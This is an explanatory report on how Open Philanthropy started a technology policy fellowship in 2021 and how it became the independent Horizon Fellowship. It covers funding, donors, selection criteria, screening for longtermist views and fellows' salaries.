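# The Horizon Fellowship and its origin in Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship

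## What the fellowships are and why Washington relies on outside experts

The Horizon Fellowship is a paid programme that brings experts in artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other emerging technologies into US policy work. Fellows take a part-time training course, find a host with the programme's help, and then work full-time for up to two years in a federal agency, congressional office or think tank in Washington, DC. Horizon reports more than 100 fellows and alumni in its call for 2027 applicants, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

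Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, opened the Horizon Fellowship in 2021 as the Technology Policy Fellowship. According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the programme's page for its second round, all 15 finalists of the first round found a host. They started work in 2022, the same year the team behind the fellowship left to form an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has run it since. Much of the original design remains, with fellows training first and then looking for a host. The first term is six months for recent graduates and twelve for everyone else, with the chance of a second.

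### Open Philanthropy and its reasons

Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, funds many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name reflected its move from one main philanthropic partner to several large donors, and that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

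Two ideas explain Open Philanthropy's interest in staffing government offices. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and part of it prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Longtermists therefore have a strong reason to care about engineered pandemics or badly controlled AI, and about the laws and agencies that might prevent them. In its 2021 announcement, Open Philanthropy said it wanted more people working where US policy overlapped with its own "longtermism-motivated work", especially in AI and biosecurity.

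Horizon has described its purpose more generally. A 2023 *Chronicle of Philanthropy* article, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, presents the young nonprofit as an attempt to close the gap between policy and emerging technology by supplying public servants who understand both.

### The Washington policy fellowship

Such fellowships existed before Open Philanthropy's, and it told applicants in its announcement that they were fairly common in Washington. Usually, an outside body, often a scientific society or a foundation, selects an expert and pays a stipend. A government office takes the expert on for a year or two, under federal rules that allow outside pay in certain cases, and assigns work much as it would to a member of staff. The office gets skilled help without drawing on its salary budget, while the expert gets into an institution that is otherwise hard to enter without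 experience of it.

The host controls fellows' daily work. Horizon's call for applicants describes that work as "fully supervised and directed" by the host. Fellows of TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, report to a senior member of the office, such as its legislative director. The sponsor's influence comes earlier, when it decides which subjects to recruit in, whom to admit and what to teach fellows before they arrive.

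Such fellowships are common. *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026), a list the U.S. Senate's employment office keeps for job seekers, includes programmes run by the American Geophysical Union, the American Chemical Society, the American Educational Research Association and the Society for Research in Child Development, among many others.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*, runs the best known of the science programmes. The programme started in 1973 with seven fellows in congressional offices, according to AAAS's *Program History*, and has since produced around 4,000 alumni. It takes scientists with doctorates and experienced engineers with master's degrees, initially for one year. The class of 2025–26 had 148 members, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Of these, 102 went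 to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, including six in a special AI cohort. Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*, a third-party listing, lists stipends of $99,000 to $129,000 a year, which are best treated as approximate.

TechCongress is younger and much narrower. Its *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows* dates its founding to 2015. The founder, Travis Moore, had spent six years on the staff of a Democratic House member, and by February 2026 the organisation had placed 140 people, according to *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), a column on QOSHE. For 2026 it offered $96,750 for the year to mid-career fellows, who have at least eight years of work or postgraduate study. Early-career fellows serve from January to October at an annual rate of $73,500.

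TechCongress had hoped to place as many as 20 fellows in that round, split evenly between the parties, but placed 15. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists eight fellows with Democrats, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee, for which it names no party. An even split matters to such a programme because either party can refuse fellows it thinks favour the other.

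Open Philanthropy also pointed applicants to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellowship, the Council on Foreign Relations' international affairs fellowship and the Scoville fellowship, which places recent graduates in think tanks. Its own Technology Policy Fellowship borrowed from all of these but differed in scope from the two science programmes, AAAS and TechCongress. AAAS recruits across all of science and has only just begun a six-person pilot outside the federal government. TechCongress recruits across technology and sends people only to Congress. The Technology Policy Fellowship concentrated on a few technologies that Open Philanthropy considered dangerous or decisive, and offered placements in agencies, Congress and think tanks.

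### The three kinds of host office

Applicants choose one of three tracks, which lead to different kinds of jobs, though all carry the title of "fellow."

In the executive branch, fellows join the departments and agencies that write, carry out and enforce policy. They research technical questions, draft and edit policy documents, coordinate with other agencies and brief senior officials. Open Philanthropy wanted strong subject expertise for these posts, but it also warned that fellows would have to manage the social and bureaucratic dynamics within and between offices. These dynamics matter because a memo may need another agency's agreement to be of much use.

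Congressional fellows do broader and faster work. They help draft bills, prepare members for hearings and meetings, explain technology to colleagues and build coalitions. Their work depends largely on whether they join a member's personal office or a committee's staff. Each member of Congress has personal staff, and each party has its own staff on each committee (Kornberg and Kinsella, *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, 2023). Personal staff cover whatever their member must vote on or answer for, while committee staff cover the committee's field.

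Technical knowledge tends to flow from committees to personal offices. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, an article for the AI news publication *Transformer*, Irwin (2026) describes committee staff preparing briefings that personal staff then interpret and adjust to their member's priorities. Most legislation also takes shape in committees, because a committee with jurisdiction over a bill can amend it and send it to the full chamber. The majority party hires most committee staff, so the experts can change when control of the House changes.

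In the TechCongress class of 2026, ten fellows went to personal offices and five to committees. Alexander Koch, with the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, works on export controls and semiconductors, while Stephen Duraiswamy, in the personal office of Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, covers science and space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. A specialist who wants to work on a subject in depth will probably be happier on a committee, but a personal office offers regular access to a member of Congress.

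Think tanks are research organisations that try to inform policymakers through analysis, and they have no public authority. Fellows join an existing research programme. Junior fellows, who are recent graduates, assist with research, write short pieces and organise events, while more experienced fellows may lead projects, publish reports and brief officials. The think tank track is the only one open to junior fellows. Outside money also raises different questions at think tanks, because donors already pay for much of their work, whereas a federal agency or a Senate committee ordinarily runs on public funds.

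### How short of expertise Washington is

Offices accept fellows partly because they are free. The stronger reason is that Congress has cut back its own sources of expertise. Noveck (2025) told a House committee in December 2025 that committee staff was roughly 40 percent below its 1980 level, and that expertise at the three main support agencies, which provide research, audits and budget estimates, had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. These figures cover every subject and don't measure AI expertise directly, but Congress now has to legislate on AI with this reduced capacity.

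In the 1990s, Congress also abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, the one body it had built for this kind of question, as a result of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, the office produced some 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. No shared technical body has replaced it.

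In a 2016 survey cited by Kornberg and Kinsella, 81 percent of senior congressional staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important," but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. The survey predates the current wave of AI, and demands on Congress have grown since. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Congress has to settle more of the detail when it writes a law. Noveck argues that this moved responsibility from career specialists to congressional offices that were already stretched.

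In October 2026 Irwin reported that no one employed directly by a House member appeared to work only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, was about to change that by recruiting an AI fellow to his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran told Irwin that every other office has someone who handles AI when it comes up, but as one subject among several. Moran's committee assignments help explain the hire, because none of them gives him staff with AI expertise on a committee that can move major AI legislation.

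Nobody keeps a register of what each House staffer works on, so "appeared" is the right word for this claim. Moran's post may not be the first of its kind, since the Washington Examiner has quoted a man who had been an "AI specialist" for Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, though the title alone does not show who paid for the job or whether it covered anything else. House members also have other help with AI. Five of the 2026 TechCongress fellows work in House personal offices, and several of them cover AI alongside energy, privacy or other subjects. An outside nonprofit pays these fellows, so some of the AI expertise closest to House members is on loan.

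Short-term help is becoming more common in the House generally. Nehls's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* traces nearly a decade of House spending records and finds that permanent entry-level jobs are gradually declining while offices take on many more interns and other temporary staff. Overall staffing rose when members' office budgets went up in 2023, then began to fall again in 2025 after budgets had stayed flat.

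The best recent data on demand for AI expertise in the executive branch comes from job listings. In 2024, federal agencies posted 318 technical listings that specified AI skills, up from 184 in 2021, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). From the start of 2025 until the study appeared in April 2026, they posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, and listings don't measure hires, but such a large drop over a longer period is hard to dismiss. Meanwhile, agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the number in 2023, although clearer reporting rules account for some of the growth.

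Scientists have also been leaving the federal government. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* counts 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health who left between December 2024 and the end of 2025. Few were probably AI specialists, but they were the sort of colleague who can tell a policy office whether a technical claim makes sense.

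None of this proves that privately funded fellows are the right remedy. The Brookings listings are mostly for people who would build, buy or oversee AI systems for an agency, whereas a policy fellow is more likely to draft a rule or brief an official. There are also public alternatives. In March, Rackey (2026) told a House panel that committees should be able to hire more trained lawyers and subject experts of their own. The executive branch also has fixed-term programs, such as the new U.S. Tech Force, which recruits people from industry and elsewhere for two years of federal service. Brookings considers such appointments useful but argues that they work best alongside investment in a stable, long-term workforce. The same caution applies to an outside fellowship, whose fellows leave after a year or two unless the host or another office finds the money to hire them.

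## Starting the programme inside a funder and making it independent

The idea for the fellowship came from a hiring problem at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in 2019. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, led CSET's research on the AI workforce and helped recruit its staff. Many people he came across understood the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was "really risky," he told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people and introduce them to others, but he knew of few programmes to send them to.

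A fellowship removes much of that risk for the employer, since the term simply ends if the match is poor. But Zwetsloot had never managed a nonprofit and had no legal entity with 501(c)(3) status, the tax exemption that lets US charities receive deductible gifts. He did know Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch and another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy agreed to support a fellowship on a trial basis and to house it while Zwetsloot ran it. By his account, the plan was always to move it to a separate organisation with several funders.

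Open Philanthropy could have taken the more conventional route of paying TechCongress or AAAS to take on more specialists in AI and biosecurity. Both already had staff, legal status and a record of placing people in Congress. A prospective applicant raised the comparison in August 2021 during a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site for the movement. Open Philanthropy answered that its fellows' experience would be very similar to that of fellows in those programmes, but that it particularly wanted to support people who shared its focus on long-term effects. If it had paid an established programme, it would probably have given up much of its say over whom to admit.

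### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

Applications for the first round closed on September 15, 2021. Open Philanthropy planned to choose the class by December and start training in January, so that congressional fellows could begin work in February 2022 and the others in spring or summer. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists a total of $2,869,940 for the 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow, with an award date of January 2022. The total included payments to the fellows and their host organisations, as well as other costs of running the programme.

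Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the fellowship, did not know in 2021 whether there would be a second round. In the August session he said the programme might stop for lack of suitable applicants or, more likely, for lack of staff and contractors who could run something so time-intensive. Money for salaries would not have solved this, because the people in charge needed both experience of Washington policy work and familiarity with Open Philanthropy's priorities. Zwetsloot, who came from a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy largely funded, was an unusually good fit.

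Moving the programme out of Open Philanthropy eased that shortage in a way that hiring internally could not, because an independent nonprofit can employ people who know Washington well but have never given much thought to its funder's priorities. Horizon had two employees in its first year and 11 in its second.

The handover came in the middle of the second round. Open Philanthropy advertised that round, for placements in 2023, under its own name, and renewing a fellowship still required its agreement, according to the programme's page. But Horizon was already screening applications in 2022, according to its tax return for that year, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon's two employees were its founders, Zwetsloot and Joan Gass. Each earned $33,750 from Horizon in 2022, about a quarter of what Gass received in 2023, so they probably joined the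 payroll in the autumn. Horizon spent $222,005 in 2022, slightly more on consultants than on staff, and made no grants. Open Philanthropy has since added a notice to the programme's page saying that it no longer runs the fellowship.

### How separate the two were

Open Philanthropy and Horizon both describe the trial as a project that Open Philanthropy paid for but had little part in running. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he ran it independently and that the relationship was "really hands-off" from the beginning. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that Horizon's team worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. Even then, he said, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." Politico described Horizon as a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively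 created" in 2022.

Zwetsloot and Levine were both answering criticism two years after the programme opened, but the documents from 2021 partly support their accounts. Consistent with the division of labour Levine described, Muehlhauser took the questions about Open Philanthropy's vision and decisions in the August session, while a separate project team with its own forum account was available for other questions.

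The same documents show that Open Philanthropy had settled a lot before anyone read an application. It chose the fields, and its announcement listed "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist interests and priorities among the things it would look for. The application form asked candidates how their plans fitted its goals. Open Philanthropy also kept some influence afterwards through its power over renewals, and it planned to pay some fellows directly with scholarship grants. Levine may well be right about who screened the candidates, but in his statement he doesn't mention who set the selection criteria.

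"Effectively created" is a fair description of Horizon's funding, since all of its income in 2022 came from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an affiliate of Open Philanthropy. But the phrase understates the founders' role, since Zwetsloot brought the idea and ran the trial. Politico asked him in 2023 what portion of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and he did not answer. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, explaining that the number was still "in flux." Horizon had by then received Good Ventures' much larger grant at least nine months earlier.

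### Horizon's income and donors

Horizon's Form 990s, the public tax returns that US charities file each year, show a large gift at the start, a year in which income roughly matched spending, and a second large intake of money in 2024.

| Year | Donations | Other income | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | none | $222,005 | $11,807,526 |
| 2023 | $3,930,916 | $420,367 | $4,214,849 | $11,895,280 |
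| 2024 | about $12.6 million | about $0.5 million | $5,243,974 | $20,024,961 |

Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives the division of income for 2023. The division for 2024 is an estimate, made by subtracting the $532,264 of investment income in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* from total revenue. The Chronicle gave a lower figure, $2.66 million, for Horizon's spending in its first year of independence. Its article appeared before the end of 2023, so the figure probably covers a different twelve months.

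Horizon's public tax returns do not include its donors' names. Charities must report large donors to the tax authority but can withhold their names from the public copy, so anyone who wants the names has to look for grants to Horizon in other organisations' returns. Grantable has done this and lists 13 grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, totalling $30.1 million. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in a single grant for general support. About $17.7 million, or 59 percent, came through charities that sponsor donor-advised funds. The largest of these were the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). The other funders on the list, including the Packard Foundation and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, gave about half a million dollars between them.

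The compilation cannot be entirely right, because Horizon reported only $29.4 million in income of every kind over the same three years.

Grantable and the Washington Examiner mistakenly date the Good Ventures grant to 2023, but Horizon had the money by the end of 2022. Its income for that year exactly equals the $11,837,990 Good Ventures grant plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and almost all of it was still in cash on December 31. Another line of the return confirms the match. To show how broad their support is, charities set aside whatever a large private donor gives above 2 percent of the total. Horizon set aside $11,599,230, which is exactly the Good Ventures grant minus 2 percent of the year's income.

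The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $6,451,344 is harder to explain. Grantable assigns it to 2022, when the two gifts from Open Philanthropy's side account for all of Horizon's income, and it is larger than all the donations Horizon reported for 2023. The other listed grants account for all but about $4.8 million of Horizon's donations over the three years, so at least $1.6 million of the foundation's figure cannot have reached Horizon as a donation in that period. Cause IQ lists the same amount, so a copying error at Grantable is unlikely. The foundation may have promised money that it paid later, or listed the wrong recipient for part of it, but the returns do not show whether either happened. Without this grant, donor-advised funds make up a little under half of the listed total and Good Ventures makes up half.

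A donor to a donor-advised fund puts money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends where the money should go. The sponsor makes the grant in its own name, so its tax return shows the recipient and the amount but not the account holder. A single line on the return can also combine several people's gifts. The stated purpose may be uninformative too. The National Philanthropic Trust gave "health" as the purpose of its $7.5 million.

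Donor-advised funds make Horizon's growing independence from Open Philanthropy hard to verify. Many wealthy people use these funds for convenience or tax reasons, so using one does not imply that a donor has something to hide. In 2024, sponsors of such funds supplied about $11.2 million, roughly 90% of that year's donations. The money could have come from dozens of new supporters or from two or three, and some of them may also have funded earlier grants. Horizon told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, which may well be true but cannot be confirmed from the public filings.

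The Chronicle named two other supporters in 2023, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Grantable's list includes $25,000 over two years from the Amado foundation but nothing under the Lonsdale fund's name, which shows that such a list can miss donors. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* argues for giving to Horizon and is written for a network of entrepreneurs who have pledged part of their wealth to charity. According to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), Horizon accepts no government or corporate money. This rule excludes AI companies as donors, but not people who made their fortunes at them.

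According to the filings, Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund provided about 42 percent of the roughly $28.4 million that Horizon received in donations from 2022 to 2024. They gave all of their share in the first year. The total share from people connected with Open Philanthropy is at least that large and could be higher.

### Funder-run or independent

Starting inside Open Philanthropy saved a great deal of time. The first planned start dates in Congress were only about five months after the application deadline, and a new nonprofit would have struggled to get tax-exempt status, find donors and set up payroll in that time. If host offices had not wanted the fellows, Open Philanthropy could also easily have ended the trial without having to close an organisation.

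A separate nonprofit costs more to run, though the difference is hard to measure. Horizon needs its own accounts, board and fundraising, and by 2024 it was paying Zwetsloot and Gass $175,000 each, together about 7 percent of its spending. Open Philanthropy had overheads too, but the 2022 grant may not include its own staff's time, so comparing that grant with Horizon's later budgets would probably make the funder-run version look cheaper than it was.

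Besides supporting its own fellows, Horizon runs workshops and a careers website and makes grants to other organisations. In 2023 these grants came to some $1.1 million, about a quarter of its spending. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, received $543,982, TechCongress $240,000 and AAAS $150,000. Open Philanthropy might have funded two of these recipients' programmes in 2021 instead of starting the fellowship that Horizon grew out of.

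The case for independence rests more on credibility. A congressional office can more comfortably accept a fellow from an organisation that takes no policy positions than from a grantmaker with declared views on AI risk. Horizon also has a fundraising policy meant to limit its donors' influence, and its board has become more independent. In 2022 the board had three voting members, two of them founders, and the tax return counted only one as independent. By 2024 it had six directors, four of whom did not work for Horizon. Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer of the United States in the first Trump administration, served on the board between those years.

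But the old name had the advantage that anyone who met an Open Philanthropy fellow knew who was paying. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the connection. That motive fits poorly with the history, since Open Philanthropy had put its own name on the programme for two rounds and published the list of fellows it paid for. But Skaggs was right about the effect. A host office that sees only Horizon's name has to do some research to learn who funded it, and even then it will find little about who gave the money that arrived in 2024.

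Horizon's independence from any one donor comes mostly from its reserves. Good Ventures' grant was unrestricted and could cover nearly three years at the 2023 rate of spending, whereas a project inside Open Philanthropy would have needed approval for each new round. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in 2023 that the launch grants gave Horizon "some runway" but that it now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. By the end of 2024 it held $20 million, almost four years of spending, which was enough to let it turn down or lose a donor. It would still have good reason to stay on friendly terms with a foundation that had given it $11.8 million in a single grant.

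## Choosing the fellows and setting their pay

Admission largely determines who becomes a fellow, because almost everyone Horizon admits goes on to a policy job in Washington. Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100 percent in its call for 2027 applicants, which Binghamton University posted. Host offices can choose among the candidates, but only after application readers have selected them.

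### Who can apply

For the 2023 class, Open Philanthropy expected most applicants to have several years of experience and demonstrated expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology. The executive branch track also required experience of teamwork and building consensus, while congressional fellows had to like building coalitions and working on several issues at once. Open Philanthropy strongly preferred a graduate degree for both tracks, and a PhD or other terminal degree for think tank fellows. Junior fellows needed only a recent bachelor's or master's degree and a "demonstrated interest" in the field.

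Open Philanthropy called these guidelines "loose and somewhat flexible." In its August 2021 question-and-answer session, the fellowship team said it asked junior fellows for a degree mainly because think tanks value traditional credentials. If a promising applicant had no degree, the team might ask possible hosts whether they would still consider the person, and base its decision largely on their answers.

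Horizon now also sorts applicants by seniority. In the 2027 round, a junior fellow typically has less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD, and a fellow has at least three years or a PhD. Horizon has added a senior level for people with 12 or more years of experience, including extensive leadership. It requires no policy experience at any level.

Horizon runs a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who already have such experience. According to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026), it offers one-year posts in federal offices to experienced AI, cybersecurity and policy professionals. An agency with an urgent vacancy would otherwise wait a long time, since someone who applied to the main fellowship in August 2026 will normally start in the summer of 2027.

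The strictest requirement is the right to work in the United States, because neither Open Philanthropy nor Horizon has sponsored visas. Permanent residents can apply but have fewer placement options than citizens. Many federal jobs require a security clearance, which non-citizens struggle to get, and agencies tend to be reluctant to hire them anyway. Congressional offices may legally take permanent residents and some temporary visa holders, though some offices may prefer citizens. Think tanks are the easiest option. For the 2023 class, Open Philanthropy also considered think tank placements for foreign students in their first year of Optional Practical Training, which lets them work after completing a US degree.

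Open Philanthropy gave another reason for favouring citizens and people likely to become citizens. It expected much of the programme's value to come from fellows' later careers in government, where many of the most influential jobs require citizenship. The drawback is that the programme turns away foreign specialists who need a visa, including some who could have been very useful to a think tank for a year or two.

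### From application to offer

In 2021, applicants wrote a personal statement, a short essay proposing one specific policy idea, and a statement on how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. For the 2023 class, Open Philanthropy asked for a CV, short answers, a 500-word essay and, from most applicants with less than five years of work experience, a university transcript. Think tank applicants also sent up to five pages of their writing. Outside advisers, whom the programme's page does not name, helped evaluate the applications.

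Horizon asks for less at the start. The first form for its 2026 class required only a CV and short answers, according to Ogar's *Horizon Fellowship 2026 (Fully-funded)* (2025), a summary on an opportunities website. Applicants who passed this stage then took a short work test and had a series of interviews. Horizon paid them for their time on the test and promised to use practices such as blind grading, in which graders do not see whose work they are reading. Its call for 2027 applicants adds reference checks.

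A work test resembles the job more closely than a transcript does, and paying applicants to take it helps those who cannot spare unpaid hours. Blind grading can keep a famous university's name from swaying graders, but it does not prevent that bias in interviews, where much of the judgement of personality takes place.

More than 80 Horizon fellows had taken up placements since 2022, and another 35 were in the 2026 class, the largest so far, according to *Senior Program Associate*, an early 2026 job notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The first class had 15 fellows, so the next three must have averaged about 22. Horizon's notices don't give the number of applicants.

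Without applicant numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the classes grew because more good people applied or because Horizon lowered its standards. Some programmes publish these numbers. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy reports nearly 800 applicants for 15 places in a new policy fellowship for quantitatively trained graduates (*Fifteen Elite Students Selected Inaugural Harris Social Impact Fellows*, 2026). An acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of quality, since heavy advertising can lower it by attracting unsuitable applicants, but rates from several years would help to show whether standards had changed.

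### Temperament before knowledge

Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2021 that it would weigh "fit" and "soft skills" more heavily than knowledge. It argued that a course can fairly easily teach the committee structure of Congress or the division of work among agencies, but that personality and communication skills are harder to change. Policy staff spend much of their time dealing with groups that have different habits and aims, and they have to work well with people they disagree with. Open Philanthropy therefore treated earlier policy work mostly as evidence of fit, which applicants could also show in other ways.

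This reasoning makes sense for these jobs, but fit is hard to measure. Interviewers can easily mistake charm, or similarity to themselves, for the ability to work with strangers.

The fellowship required no experience, but at least five of the first 15 fellows had already worked in or for a federal agency, according to Open Philanthropy's biographies of the class. Joseph Keller, for example, had completed an AAAS fellowship at the National Science Foundation and then handled congressional and federal relations for the American Psychological Association. Experienced people are safer choices, and they may be more useful to a host from the first day. But a programme meant to help people enter policy work gains less from admitting someone who could probably have found a policy job without it.

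Open Philanthropy also defined technical expertise loosely. It told applicants that people in Washington used the term more broadly than people in San Francisco did, so someone from health technology could usually present their experience as relevant to AI or biosecurity even if they had never built a machine learning system or worked on pandemic preparedness. For a junior fellow, some relevant classes or a term paper might be enough. The first class included Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers while working at NVIDIA, and Shayna Korol, a health journalist and researcher who became a junior biosecurity fellow.

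Horizon defines expertise broadly, counting coursework, policy writing and "deep self-study" as possible evidence. For the 2026 class, it said it would also assess expertise during the application process and expected competitive applicants to be able to explain concepts in their field to a non-technical expert. This is a sensible test because fellows do a lot of explaining, but it is weaker evidence that a fellow could spot an error in a company's technical claims. An office that wants a fellow because it has no technical staff may not notice if the fellow lacks that skill. Requiring a doctorate in machine learning would reduce that risk, but it would exclude most of the lawyers, doctors and historians whom Horizon says it has helped into policy.

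### Whether applicants were screened for belief

Of the published criteria, those for an applicant's outlook changed most. The table leaves out the criteria for skills and expertise. It draws on Open Philanthropy's announcement and programme page, a document reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and three later notices: *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* and the call for 2027.

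| Published | Class | Outlook or motivation sought |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | "Sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities," plus a statement on how the applicant's plans fitted the funder's goals |
| 2022, programme page | 2023 | Interest, experience or expertise relevant to the long-term effects of AI and biosecurity on society |
| August 2022, separate document | 2023 | People who shared the funder's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts, with no "particular worldview or affiliation" expected |
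| 2024 | 2025 | "Demonstrated interest in emerging technology" |
| 2025 | 2026 | People "passionate about making a difference" who want to work on challenging problems related to emerging technology |
| 2026 | 2027 | People who want to use their expertise on "the hardest problems in emerging technology policy" |

In October 2023, spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that neither organisation screened potential fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. The Washington Examiner reported in November 2025 that Horizon has also said it does not screen for ideological alignment.

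These denials are hard to reconcile with the criteria for the first class. Longtermism is a view about what matters most, so asking for alignment with it meant asking about applicants' values. The 2021 wording did not strictly require applicants to believe in catastrophe, since someone could care about AI's long-term effects and doubt that it threatens human survival. Applicants had good reason to think that their views counted, although Open Philanthropy did not say how much weight the statement about its goals carried, and reviewers may have given it little.

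The wording for the 2023 class was milder. The August 2022 document said the programme valued "ideological diversity," but an applicant with no interest in catastrophic risks would still have expected to be at a disadvantage. By October 2023, Politico found that Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the language about shared interests. The denials are consistent with what Horizon has published since.

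At least three of the 15 fellows in the first class had worked at institutes concerned with existential or long-term risk: Di Cooke at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Jassi Pannu at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Hadrien Pouget at the Center on Long-Term Risk. That is a large share, given how small these institutes are. Selection may not be the only cause, since Open Philanthropy had announced the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people with such backgrounds were likely to see it.

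Most of the other biographies show no such link. Michael Yang had researched algorithmic fairness, and Krystal Jackson had worked on a Census Bureau project on bias and AI. Critics quoted by Politico feared that Open Philanthropy's network would draw attention away from these subjects. We can't tell what the fellows believe from their past jobs, but we can tell that they didn't all come from existential-risk institutes.

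Horizon has also changed somewhat where it advertises. Its notice for the 2025 class appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about catastrophic AI risk. For the 2027 class, it also posted on a Rutgers University job board, which reaches students who may never have heard of longtermism.

Some of the best evidence that Horizon did not require fellows in later classes to worry about existential risk from AI comes from a critic, Dickens (2024). In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he looked at six AI-related achievements that Horizon had highlighted and judged none of them clearly useful for reducing existential risk. One was an article arguing that people should not worry about such risk. Dickens favours pausing AI development and spent only an hour or two on each organisation, so his overall verdict on Horizon deserves limited weight. But the article is a sign that Horizon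 was willing to support, and even promote, a fellow who rejected the concern.

In late 2025 Samin, in *Samin's Shortform*, complained that many people had not yet realised that "Horizon people are not x-risk-pilled," that is, not convinced that existential risk from AI is a priority. Samin based this on conversations and later added that some readers had had different experiences with a minority of Horizon people. One commenter replied that Horizon had never claimed to hold this view and that secretly acting on it would be a problem. A source close to Horizon also told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views on effective altruism varied widely and that some were sceptical.

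In the LessWrong discussion of the same complaint, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, one commenter argued that asking people whether they care about existential risk is a poor test, because they can easily say yes without making it a priority or having thought much about it. The commenter preferred to ask what a candidate would tell a senator who wanted to know about AI, or what they would work on if they could choose freely. Another participant replied that people working on AI safety had been "burnt" many times by funding those who said they were concerned, because they had not asked enough about what those people really believed.

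Applicants could easily guess what the funder hoped to read in the 2021 statement of motivation, which was the weakness the first commenter described. A belief test would also shrink the applicant pool and give host offices a reason to distrust the fellows. Without one, a donor worried about catastrophe may fund people who work against its aims, as another commenter said some fellows were doing.

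Horizon probably considers applicants' opinions to some extent. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that he wanted fellows who were "humble" and who brought "a variety of perspectives." To choose for variety, Horizon needs at least a rough idea of what applicants think.

### Pay as a filter

Fellows' salaries have risen much faster than junior fellows' salaries.

| Class | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow | Health or benefits allowance |
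|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | no such level | $15,000 |
| 2026 | $75,000 | $113,000 | no such level | $15,000 |
| 2027 | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more | $17,000 |

Members of each class could also get up to $3,000 for moving to Washington and $3,000 for professional development. From the 2023 class to the 2027 class, the salary for fellows rose 24 percent and the salary for junior fellows rose 11 percent, though inflation accounts for part of both increases. In 2026, Horizon's salary of $113,000 was already about 17 percent above TechCongress's rate for people with at least eight years of experience.

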